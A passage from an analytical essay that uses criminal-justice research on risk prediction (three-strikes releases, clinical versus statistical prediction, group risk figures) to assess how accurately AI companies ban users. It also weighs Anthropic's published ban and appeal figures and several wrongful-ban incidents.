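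So a hospital that simply wanted to make as few mistakes as possible should have ignored the rule. But, as with account restrictions, the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Suppose a missed assault is w times as bad as a needless detention. Releasing everyone then costs 14 × w, and detaining the flagged patients costs 3 × w + 25. Detention is better when:

11 × w > 25

That means w has to be more than about 2.3. An assault is surely more than 2.3 times as bad as a week of needless detention, but it's hard to believe that it's more than 2.3 times as bad as 14 years of it, which is how long these patients had typically been detained.

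The calculation also assumes that detention prevents the assault. Steadman followed a later group of criminal defendants, and about four in ten assaulted someone while in a maximum-security hospital, so detention had partly changed who was at risk.

### California's third-strikers

California's 1994 law counts each conviction for a "serious" or "violent" felony, from murder to burglary, as a strike. A person with one strike gets double the normal sentence for any new felony. Under the original law, a person with two strikes got at least 25 years to life for any new felony, even a minor theft or drug offense. Other states passed similar laws but rarely used them. *Crime and Punishment in California* (Zimring, Kamin and Hawkins, 1999) reports that California's law had produced nine times as many mandatory prison sentences as the laws of the other 25 three-strikes states and the federal government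 combined.

In November 2012, California's voters passed Proposition 36, which generally limits the life sentence to people whose third felony is also serious or violent. It also let prisoners already serving life for a lesser third felony ask a court for a shorter sentence. *Three Strikes Resentencing under Proposition 36 (2012)* (Skog and Lacoe, 2025), a study for the California Policy Lab at the University of California, traced about 2,200 people released this way. Black people made up 46 percent of them, compared with 24 percent of everyone who left the state's prisons in fiscal year 2018–19.

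Within three years of release, 25 percent of the third-strikers had a conviction for a new crime, compared with 42 percent of the 2018–19 group. Most of the new convictions were for misdemeanors. About 2 percent of the third-strikers had a conviction for a serious or violent felony. That figure is slightly too low because the researchers counted only each person's first new conviction, so someone convicted of petty theft and then of robbery would appear under petty theft. About 3 percent returned to prison for a serious or violent felony.

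These people had received life sentences because they were classified under the law as persistent and dangerous criminals, yet three-quarters of them went three years without any conviction. These figures don't quite show that most of them were wrongly classified.

Courts had some say over who got out, because a judge could refuse anyone who posed an "unreasonable risk of danger to public safety". Judges seem to have used this power sparingly at first. By April 2014, they had granted 96 percent of the petitions they had decided, according to the *Proposition 36 Progress Report* (2014), by the Stanford Law School Three Strikes Project and the NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund. But about half of the eligible prisoners were still waiting for a decision, and the easier cases may have come first. The prison system had estimated that about 3,000 people were eligible, so several hundred apparently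 never applied or didn't succeed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

Age is the more serious problem. Skog and Lacoe (2025), in *The Role of Second Look Policies in Reforming California's Approach to Incarceration*, report that the median third-striker was almost 53 at release and had served nearly 16 years. People commit less crime as they get older. The low reconviction rate shows that most of these people weren't very dangerous in their fifties, but a judge who sentenced one of them at 37 might still have been right that the person would be dangerous for the next few years.

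| Age at release | Third-strikers with a new conviction | All releases with a new conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 34% | 36% |
| 45–49 | 31% | 31% |
| 50–54 | 23% | 38% |
| 55–59 | 23% | 25% |
| 60 and over | 14% | 17% |

At most ages, the two groups' reconviction rates hardly differ. If the 2018–19 group had been as old as the third-strikers, its overall reconviction rate would have been about 30 percent instead of 42 percent, so age accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from people aged 50 to 54. The rate for all releases at that age is oddly high, well above the rate for people five years younger.

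The result reverses among people who had served at least 15 years. In that group, 22 percent of the third-strikers had a new conviction, compared with 7 percent of the 2018–19 group. People who serve that long have usually committed a violent crime, and many probably got out only after a parole board had judged them safe. The third-strikers, by contrast, were mostly in prison for property or drug crimes and had long records.

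Among the third-strikers, each additional earlier conviction was associated with a reconviction rate about 1.8 percentage points higher, after allowing for age and other traits. Each additional year of age was associated with a rate about 1.2 points lower, so ten years of aging roughly offset six or seven convictions. A count of strikes that never expires doesn't account for aging. All the traits together explained less than 7 percent of the variation in who was convicted again, so a risk score based on them would have little predictive power.

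The same figures give a rough estimate of what it would have cost to keep these people in prison. Researchers could follow 2,177 of them for three years. Holding them for that time would have taken about 6,500 years of imprisonment and prevented the crimes behind about 50 first convictions after release for serious or violent felonies, 175 for lesser felonies and 315 for misdemeanors. That is about 130 years of imprisonment for each person convicted of a serious or violent felony, or about $6 million at the roughly $47,000 a year that California spent on each prisoner in 2010. The true cost per crime would be lower because many crimes never lead to a conviction, though older prisoners also cost more to care for.

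Short follow-ups can make a release look safer than it was. The 2014 progress report, whose publishers strongly supported the reform, gave a return-to-prison rate of 1.3 percent for the people released, compared with over 30 percent for other prisoners. But the people released had been out for only nine months on average. After three years, about 12 percent had returned.

### Other people California released

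California has released other classes of prisoner since then, with very different results. Proposition 47, passed in 2014, turned many drug and theft felonies into misdemeanors. The other reform in the table below began in 2018 and concerned felony murder. Under that rule, someone who took part in a crime such as robbery could be guilty of murder if an accomplice killed the victim.

| Group | Median time in prison | Grounds for refusing release as too dangerous | New conviction within a year |
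|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 36: third-strikers | 15.7 years | Unreasonable risk to public safety | 8% |
| Proposition 47: drug and property crimes | 1 year | Risk of one of eight very grave felonies, such as murder | 29% |
| Felony murder reform | 14.4 years | None | 3% |
| All releases, 2018–19 | 1 to 2 years | Does not apply | 21% |

Within three years of release, 57 percent of the people freed under Proposition 47 had a new conviction, compared with 42 percent of all released prisoners. They were younger than the third-strikers, had served short sentences and often had long records. A prediction that they would reoffend would have been right more often than not, so releasing a group of prisoners doesn't always show that most of them were harmless. But only about 5 percent had a new conviction for a serious or violent felony, so a prediction of serious harm would have been wrong about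 nearly all of them.

The felony murder group had the lowest reconviction rate of the three, even though courts had convicted its members of murder or a related crime and the reform didn't ask judges to consider public safety. For most of them, this was their first time in prison. The seriousness of a crime can be a very poor guide to whether the person will do it again, which is a problem for any rule that uses seriousness to estimate risk. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating one very alarming request as proof that a user is dangerous.

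### Whether the threat of a third strike reduced crime

A three-strikes law could also prevent crime by deterring people who are still free. Crime was already falling in California and the rest of the country when the law took effect, so the fall that followed is poor evidence that the law worked.

Zimring and colleagues instead compared the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego before and after the law. If the law deterred people who already had strikes, they should have made up a smaller share of arrests afterwards. Their share barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the law had failed to deter crime. Critics replied that these statistics couldn't rule out a deterrent effect, and offered some evidence of one.

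*Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) provides the best evidence for deterrence. It compares two groups of people who had been tried twice for crimes that count as strikes. One group had two strikes, while the other had only one because one of the trials had ended in a conviction for a lesser crime. Such outcomes depend partly on luck, such as whether a good witness turns up, so the groups should be similar except that only people with two strikes faced life in prison for their next felony.

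Police arrested the people with two strikes about 15 to 20 percent less often after their release, depending on the calculation. The researchers found a similar difference in Texas, which has a comparable law, but none in New York or Illinois, which have no such law. This suggests that the threat of a longer sentence caused the difference, but the effect was modest for such a large increase. The researchers estimate that the law lengthened a typical sentence from about five years to 22, so a 10 percent longer sentence reduced arrests by only about 1.2 percent.

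However, the two groups in California weren't quite alike. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests on average (7.6 against 8.5) and were slightly older at their first one, so they may have already been less inclined to crime. The reduction was also mostly in drug arrests, which were 31 percent lower, and if one dealer stops selling drugs, another may take over his customers. For the major violent and property crimes, the difference was 0.3 percent, with a margin of about 20 percent either way. The law might have deterred some of those crimes, but there is little evidence in the data that it did.

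Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, raises a further problem with the comparison. Defendants facing a strike had more reason to refuse a plea bargain, and the share of cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10 percent after the law. The people who ended up with two strikes may therefore have differed from the others by more than luck.

Iyengar's own estimates are larger. She calculates that the law reduced offending by 20 percent among people with one strike and 28 percent among people with two. But she finds that people with two strikes became 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime, and that some offenders moved to neighboring states with milder laws.

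| Earlier strikes | Sentence for theft | Sentence for robbery | Extra years for robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 6 years | 4 |
| One | 4 years | 12 years | 8 |
| Two | 25 years to life | 25 years to life | 0 |

Someone with two strikes who has decided to steal might as well rob, because the penalty is the same and a robbery may bring in more money. In Iyengar's model, raising the penalty for minor crimes makes fewer people offend, but closing the gap between the penalties for minor and serious crimes makes more of the remaining offenders choose serious ones.

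The theory is sensible, but her test of it seems to rest on a misreading of the law. She compares people who committed the same crimes in a different order, and assumes that someone who committed a burglary and then a theft had two strikes, while someone who committed the theft first had only one. But as Skog and Lacoe describe the law, only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, which excludes ordinary theft. Both people therefore had one strike and faced the same penalty, so it is unclear what comparing them measures.

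In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) compared states and found that the laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run, with little sign of any reduction in other crimes. Most states hardly ever used their laws, so it is hard to see how the laws could have caused an increase that large. A robber facing life in prison might kill a witness to avoid it, but some other difference between the states may explain much of the increase.

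An AI company could create the same incentive by banning users for a third violation of any kind. A user with two violations would have little reason to choose a minor violation over a serious one, since either would lead to a ban. Lighter penalties for minor violations, even repeated ones, would avoid this.

### Threats that people know about

Some of the stronger evidence for deterrence comes from threats that officials made to particular people. In August 2006, Italy released about 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, by suspending up to three years of their sentences. If they committed another serious crime within five years, they would have to serve the suspended time on top of any new sentence. For each additional month of suspended time, the chance of returning to prison in the first seven months fell by 0.16 percentage points, from an average of about 11.5 percent, so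 a person with an extra year suspended was about 2 points less likely to return. However, people with more suspended time had also spent less time in prison for their original crime, which may itself have made them less likely to reoffend.

Quick, mild penalties have had mixed results. In Hawaii, a judge warned people on probation that every missed appointment or failed drug test would lead to an immediate, short jail stay. In a randomized trial with 493 people, police arrested 21 percent of those assigned to the program and 47 percent of those on ordinary probation within a year. But when four places on the mainland copied the program, police arrested 40 percent of those assigned to it and 44 percent of those on ordinary probation over nearly two years.

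## Whether judging the individual is more accurate

Risk scales and strikes laws misclassify many people. Having somebody look at each case instead would reduce mistakes only if people judge individuals better than formulas do, and for about a century researchers have mostly found that they don't.

### Experts against formulas

The earliest known comparison is a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois, published by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and type of crime, were favorable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

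Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, and sources disagree about how accurate they were. Grove and Meehl write that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count predicted both success and failure at least as well as either of two psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, probably the hardest ones, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

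By 1954, when Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such comparisons. In one, counselors predicted new college students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only one test score and the high school record was as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men. In another, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale predicted how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale's predictions were correct about 81 percent of the time, and the psychiatrists' about 45 percent.

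Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. So the psychiatrists noticed useful things, but the scale combined them better.

Grove and four colleagues later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure, and published the results in 2000. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the other 64 were close. "Clearly" meant a gap of about ten percentage points when accuracy was near 50 percent, so some of the close results may include differences that would matter to a user facing a ban. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more.

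### Why formulas tend to win

Recht argues that this outcome is almost inevitable if researchers score predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose that a share q of the people with the same recorded facts will reoffend, and that someone predicts a probability p for each of them. A common penalty for error is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for those who don't. The average penalty is:

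q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the penalty is lowest when p = q, the group's actual rate. If q is 30 percent, predicting 30 percent for everyone gives a penalty of 0.21. A judge who goes by hunches, predicting 10 percent for half the people and 50 percent for the other half, gets 0.25 if the hunches are unrelated to who reoffends.

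Although the best possible rule is a formula, a particular formula might still predict worse than a particular person, especially if it uses old data. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the systems lose accuracy as people change. Misuse probably changes faster than most behavior, since attackers can reword a request as soon as a filter blocks it.

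The proof also assumes that the person and the formula have the same facts. A reviewer who reads a whole conversation may have much more information than a detector that scored one message. But the counselors' interviews suggest that extra facts sometimes don't make judgments more accurate.

### How well psychiatrists predict violence

In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one in three predictions of violence (quoted in Steadman, 2000, *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*). The predictions concerned people in institutions who had a mental illness and had already been violent.

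That figure makes the experts look worse than they were, because it covers only the people they flagged. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000) re-examines one of the studies behind it. Clinicians predicted that 49 of 435 people would be violent, and 35 percent of those 49 were. They predicted that the other 386 wouldn't be, and were right about 92 percent of them. Only 11 percent of the whole group became violent, so the people the clinicians flagged were more than three times as likely to become violent as the group overall.

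Mossman calculates an average AUC of 0.67 for clinicians across four long-term studies, with individual studies ranging from 0.48 to 0.82. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The average falls within the range of 0.57 to 0.75 that the large 2022 review found for modern sentencing tools, although the people and outcomes were different. Mossman still concludes from other research that simple formulas usually predict violence better than clinicians do.

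In the earlier example with 100 million users, 8.3 percent of flagged users were misusers, and a ban after review seemed reasonable if 90 percent of the bans were right. To reach 90 percent, an AI company's reviewers would have to be 100 times as likely to confirm a flag on a misuser as on a harmless person. The clinicians in the study of 435 people were only about four times as likely to flag someone who became violent as someone who didn't. Reviewers no better than that would raise the share of correct bans to about 28 percent.

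Recognizing working ransomware in a conversation is easier than predicting what a patient will do over the next five years, so a ratio of 100 may be realistic for a reviewer deciding whether a request broke the rules. It seems very optimistic for predicting whether the user will break them again.

Judging people individually doesn't prevent errors about groups either. Steadman describes research in which clinicians assessed each patient separately but predicted violence much better for men than for women, because they underestimated how common violence was among the women.

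### Untrained people against COMPAS

In 2018 Dressel and Farid published an experiment that seemed to undermine the case for using formulas to predict reoffending. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend within two years were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

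Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all of them useful, and learned after each guess whether they were right, which judges rarely do. The researchers ran new experiments with 645 participants and gave this feedback to half of the groups. The table shows the results for the Broward County defendants.

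| | Any new arrest (48% were arrested) | New arrest for violence (11% were arrested) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% right | 83% right |
| People without feedback | 62% right | 60% right |
| COMPAS | 65% right | 89% right |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% right | 89% right |
| Predicting that nobody is arrested | 52% right | 89% right |

People did about as well as COMPAS when nearly half of the defendants were arrested again, but much worse when few were. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them how low the rate was. Feedback fixed most of this within 50 cases. However, COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy in the last column was no better than that of a rule that never flags anyone.

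A fairer test is whether people can rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues tried this with two other groups of offenders, adding ten facts about matters such as work and drinking. In one group, the half that participants ranked riskiest contained 58 percent of those who reoffended, while a random half would have contained about 50 percent. The riskiest half contained 74 percent when ranked by an existing risk tool and 80 percent when ranked by the researchers' formula. In the other group the gap was smaller, with 57 percent for participants, 62 percent for the tool and 66 percent for the formula. People made little use of the extra facts but weren't confused by them, while the formula improved.

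Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, infers that judges would probably do much worse alone than with a valid risk assessment. This is plausible, and Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which tools predicted more accurately than judges and correctional officers. But the participants in Lin and colleagues' own study were members of the public paid a few dollars for their predictions, and a judge or trained reviewer might try harder.

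AI companies should worry most about the result for rare violence, because their reviewers also look for something rare and may seldom learn whether they were right. The participants overestimated risk most under those conditions. A company could mix accounts it already knows to be harmless or malicious into the reviewers' caseload and tell them afterwards how they did.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person can sometimes see what a formula misses. In his best-known example, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. It would be silly to stick with that estimate after learning that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast.

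Parole boards and psychiatrists often believe they have found a "broken leg", a fact about the individual that justifies overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that these experts must usually be wrong. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they aren't.

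Suppose a reviewer and a formula each classify 1,000 accounts. They agree on 800 and are right about 560 of those. On the other 200, the reviewer is right 90 times and the formula 110 times. In total, the formula gets 670 accounts right and the reviewer 650.

The argument is sound for the 64 studies in which the formula was clearly more accurate than the experts. Where they were about equally accurate, the experts must have been right about half the time when they disagreed with the formula, so their disagreements neither helped nor hurt accuracy on average. The argument also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the only penalty available is a permanent ban, a reviewer who clears many harmless users and a few misusers might do less damage than the formula, even if the reviewer is less accurate.

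Grove and Meehl add that most disagreements may not involve broken legs, and that the expert may have weighed the usual facts badly. Suppose 20 of the 200 disagreements are real broken legs and the reviewer is right about 18 of them. A reviewer who overruled the formula only in those 20 cases would get 686 accounts right, more than either the formula or the reviewer alone. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should overrule a formula only when they have a very clear reason. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

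Slobogin reports that in later research, people who adjusted risk scores often made them less accurate, partly because they speculated and partly because they counted the same thing twice. For example, an evaluator might raise the estimate because of a long criminal record that the formula has already counted. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake by seeing an account's twelve earlier flags and taking them as confirmation of the thirteenth. It would be safer to hide the flag count until the reviewer has read the conversation.

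The broken leg is so convincing because anyone can see the cast and knows how it affects a person's plans. The recruiter who reported losing a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés may have had a reason nearly that good, because a reviewer can see that a document is a résumé. A user who writes "I'm a security researcher" has a much weaker reason, because an attacker can write the same thing.

Another way to limit overrides is to give people only the cases that a formula can't sort. Steadman and his colleagues built a decision tree that put 73 percent of 939 psychiatric patients into a high-risk or low-risk class and left the rest unclassified. About 5 percent of the low-risk patients were violent in their first 20 weeks back in the community, compared with 45 percent of the high-risk ones. If a company used a score to lift restrictions on low-risk accounts, its reviewers could spend their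 time on the others. It couldn't safely ban high-risk accounts without review if more than half of them were harmless, just as more than half of the high-risk patients were not violent.

### Whether a group's figure applies to one person

Some critics of risk scales argue that a court can learn almost nothing about one member of a group from a figure for the whole group. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, point out that tools built from group data inform life-and-death decisions about individuals, and ask how precise the tools are in a single case.

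They were defending their study of a scale that sorts violent offenders into nine risk categories. They had calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk of further violence for the fifth category as a group was between 27 and 44 percent. For an individual in that category, they put the range at 3 to 91 percent, and they concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

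They used a standard formula for the uncertainty in an observed rate. If r is the rate and n is the number of people observed, the range is:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A rate of 35 percent among about 115 people gives 27 to 44 percent. Keeping the rate at 35 percent and setting n to 1 gives 3 to 91 percent.

But one person either reoffends or doesn't, so the observed rate for that person is 0 or 100 percent and can't be 35. With n fixed at 1, the range also depends only on the rate, so it would be just as wide if everyone in the category had a risk of exactly 35 percent. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call the argument seriously mistaken and warn that it would apply equally to medical prognosis and insurance. They take no position on whether courts should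 use such scales.

An individual's risk is uncertain in a way the formula doesn't measure. Imrey and Dawid explain that a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. A figure of 35 percent could mean that everyone's risk is close to 35 percent, or that some people are very dangerous and most are not. Researchers see only one outcome per person, so the reoffending rate alone can't show which is true.

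A group average can still be the best guide available for judging an individual. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds matter to his choice even though he plays only once. Experts who claim to judge only the individual also rely on groups, because their experience consists of what they remember about other people.

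A user has a better objection if the company has chosen the wrong group. Everyone belongs to many groups with different risks, and ten yes-or-no facts about a person define 1,024 of them. The virologist with three flags, for example, can reasonably ask the company to compare her with other virologists.

### What a hearing adds

The studies Meehl collected compare ways of weighing facts already gathered. A hearing can correct those facts. If a stranger used a stolen password to send the requests, the company's record is wrong about the user, and even a perfect formula would give the wrong answer. So a hearing can make decisions more accurate even if whoever runs it is worse at weighing evidence than the formula.

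Slobogin proposes a division of labor for courts that would also suit AI companies. An independent body would decide whether a risk tool works in general, because a judge who hears two rival experts is poorly equipped to decide that. The judge in each case would check whether the defendant has the traits the tool counted and whether the evaluator scored them correctly. At an AI company, outside researchers could test the detector, while a reviewer would check who made the requests and what they asked for.

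People also want reasons, and a human decision-maker doesn't always give them. Mossman argues that simple formulas are easier to inspect than a clinician's hunch. A man who scored four points on Greenwood's scale could ask which four and dispute any of them. A classifier trained on millions of messages has no such short list of points, but the company could at least show the user which requests it objected to. A form reply that only confirms the ban gives the user nothing to correct, even if a person read the appeal.

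A hearing can also bring out relevant facts unrelated to risk. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes. Two users may be equally likely to misuse a model, but one may have an idle account while the other runs a business that depends on access. A more accurate detector still wouldn't show that a ban would harm the second user far more.

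## Ban and appeal figures, and individual cases

For most people who lose an AI account, an appeal is the closest thing to a hearing. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. These figures give only a rough minimum for how often it bans the wrong person.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

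| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In early 2026, about 11 percent of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded and Anthropic reversed about 0.4 percent of its bans, but neither figure is an error rate.

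The owners of about 96.5 percent of banned accounts didn't appeal, so the 0.4 percent would be an error rate only if all of them deserved the ban. Many probably knew they had broken the rules, and someone running thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal for each one. But a person wrongly banned after using Claude twice to plan a holiday might switch to ChatGPT instead of appealing.

The 11 percent figure, by contrast, probably overstates the share of bans that were wrong. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, so wrong bans should be more common among appealed bans than among all bans. If they were equally common in both, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months.

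Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, and it can make the same mistake twice. Let w be the share of bans that are wrong, a the chance that a wrongly banned user appeals, and c the chance that such an appeal succeeds. If Anthropic never reverses a correct ban, then:

reversals ÷ bans = w × a × c

The left side is 0.37 percent for early 2026. Nobody outside the company knows a or c, so the table tries some invented values.

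| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Bans that are wrong | Accounts wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.8% | 93,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 3.7% | 420,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 15% | 1.7 million |

All three rows fit the published totals, but so would a far worse system. In an earlier example, 92 percent of a detector's flags were wrong. If 92 percent of Anthropic's bans were also wrong, and innocent and guilty users appealed equally often, rejecting almost nine in ten appeals from innocent people would produce these figures. That scenario is hard to believe, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

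Even w is only a false discovery rate, not the share of harmless users who get banned.

In the 2026 figures, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold from the previous six months, but reversals rose about 25-fold. The higher overturn rate could mean that Anthropic started banning more carelessly, or that its reviewers became more careful or more lenient. It could also mean that Anthropic banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. For example, a user who seemed to be in an unsupported country may be able to show that she wasn't.

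Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Either the company began counting more kinds of ban or it began describing the same count more fully, so the later totals may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

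Anthropic does publish a separate figure for one kind of serious misuse. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American clearinghouse that collects them. Even if every report came from a different banned account, those accounts would make up only about 0.13 percent of the bans. The other bans could be for anything from writing ransomware to signing up in a country where the service isn't offered.

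### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish comparable totals for its AI services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports (126,597 for the first half of 2026) and government requests for user data, but not for bans, appeals or reversals.

OpenAI publishes moderation figures for the European Union, where the law requires them, but they are hard to use for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the figures don't separate people who were only warned from people who lost access. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both.

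In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could lead to termination. In the section on accuracy and possible error rates, it gave no error rate for terminations, but said that trained staff usually reviewed the individual violations and that a person reviewed appeals. It also reported that its moderation model had improved by 42 percent on an internal test, which doesn't show how often the model was wrong before or after.

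Google's EU report for late 2024 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU law.

### When outsiders review the bans

Social media companies have more experience with account bans, and their users in the EU can take disputes to an independent body. The *Transparency Report* of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, describes its attempts to review these bans between April 2025 and March 2026. It handled disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, but not about chatbots.

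When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Most of those cases concerned posts that a platform had left up. For account suspensions, it disagreed in 35 percent of cases, but it had reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 that were eligible.

The number is small because platforms rarely sent the evidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts, or about 2 percent. In some disputes, platforms told the centre they couldn't find the content. In others, they sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description.

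If a platform sends nothing, the centre may decide for the user by default, as it did 7,378 times. These defaults only show that the platform didn't respond. If they are counted as mistakes, platforms were wrong in 88 percent of all disputes, but most of that figure is defaults. The 35 percent isn't reliable either. Platforms may find it easiest to send evidence when the evidence is good, which would make their bans look better than they are. But people who take a case to an outside body may also have unusually strong cases, which would have the opposite effect.

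The centre normally asks for the last post before a suspension. That may be enough if that post alone caused the ban, but not if the ban was for accumulated strikes. Some platforms have argued that bans for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content are outside the centre's powers, but the centre disagrees.

The case of a user in Romania shows why the earlier strikes matter. TikTok suspended the account for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone in a protected group. It recommended restoring the post and removing the strike, and TikTok did both. If a platform bans people after three strikes and each strike has an independent 10 percent chance of being a mistake, about 27 percent of its bans would depend on at least one mistaken strike. A reviewer who checked only the last strike would find no mistake in about two-thirds of those bans.

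Companies' own overturn rates also vary widely. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42 percent of EU users' appeals about Tumblr in late 2025, nearly four times Anthropic's rate for early 2026. The comparison doesn't show that Tumblr makes more mistakes, because Automattic's figure includes appeals about individual posts, and an approved appeal may change a decision rather than reverse it.

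There is some evidence that companies uphold bans they would not defend in public. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans on Facebook and Instagram. Meta wouldn't comment on the general problem but often reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Meta may have restored a few accounts just to avoid bad publicity. Still, if even some of those bans were wrong, c in the formula above is well below 100 percent for users who can't get a journalist to help.

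Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for breaking its fraud rules, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). In another case, Meta deleted a community organizer's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

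Meta responded that its new AI moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that its older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper asked about. The 13 percent figure is hard to interpret without the staff's error rate. If staff were wrong in 10 percent of decisions, the AI would be wrong in 8.7 percent. The total number of mistakes could also rise if the AI makes many more decisions than staff did.

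### One fault, thousands of bans

Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts because its AI moderation mistook harmless images, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content. The bans bypassed human review. This account comes from an AI-generated summary in an incident database. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* also reports that Discord has fixed the bug and is restoring the accounts.

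Waiting for several flags wouldn't have helped someone who posts chess puzzles every day, just as it doesn't help the virologist described earlier. Discord could recognize a chessboard as harmless once it looked, but judging a question about viral proteins might take an expert.

OpenAI had a similar failure on June 5, 2026, when an issue caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", according to Pingoru's copy of the company's status updates, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI restored access the same day, then found more affected users, and closed the incident the next morning. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or what caused the issue. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) reports another mistake later that month, which involved subscriptions rather than suspensions.

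When a company restores accounts in bulk, users may get them back without appealing. Anthropic doesn't say whether its reversals include such cases. If they don't, the 42,000 is too low even as a count of the mistakes the company has recognized. If they do, a single fault could account for much of the jump in 2026, although Anthropic's report gives no evidence of one.

Appealing quickly may have hurt some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron claims to have appealed a ban immediately, received an automatic rejection and stayed banned, while people who waited got their accounts back. An OpenAI representative replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed it manually. The representative dated the mass suspension to July 5, which may be a mistake for June 5 or refer to another event.

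Outsiders can't tell who is right about the ban, but both sides agree that support staff couldn't reopen a final decision. If the ban was a mistake, it would still appear in an appeals table as an upheld ban, just as a correct one would.

### Security workers and biologists

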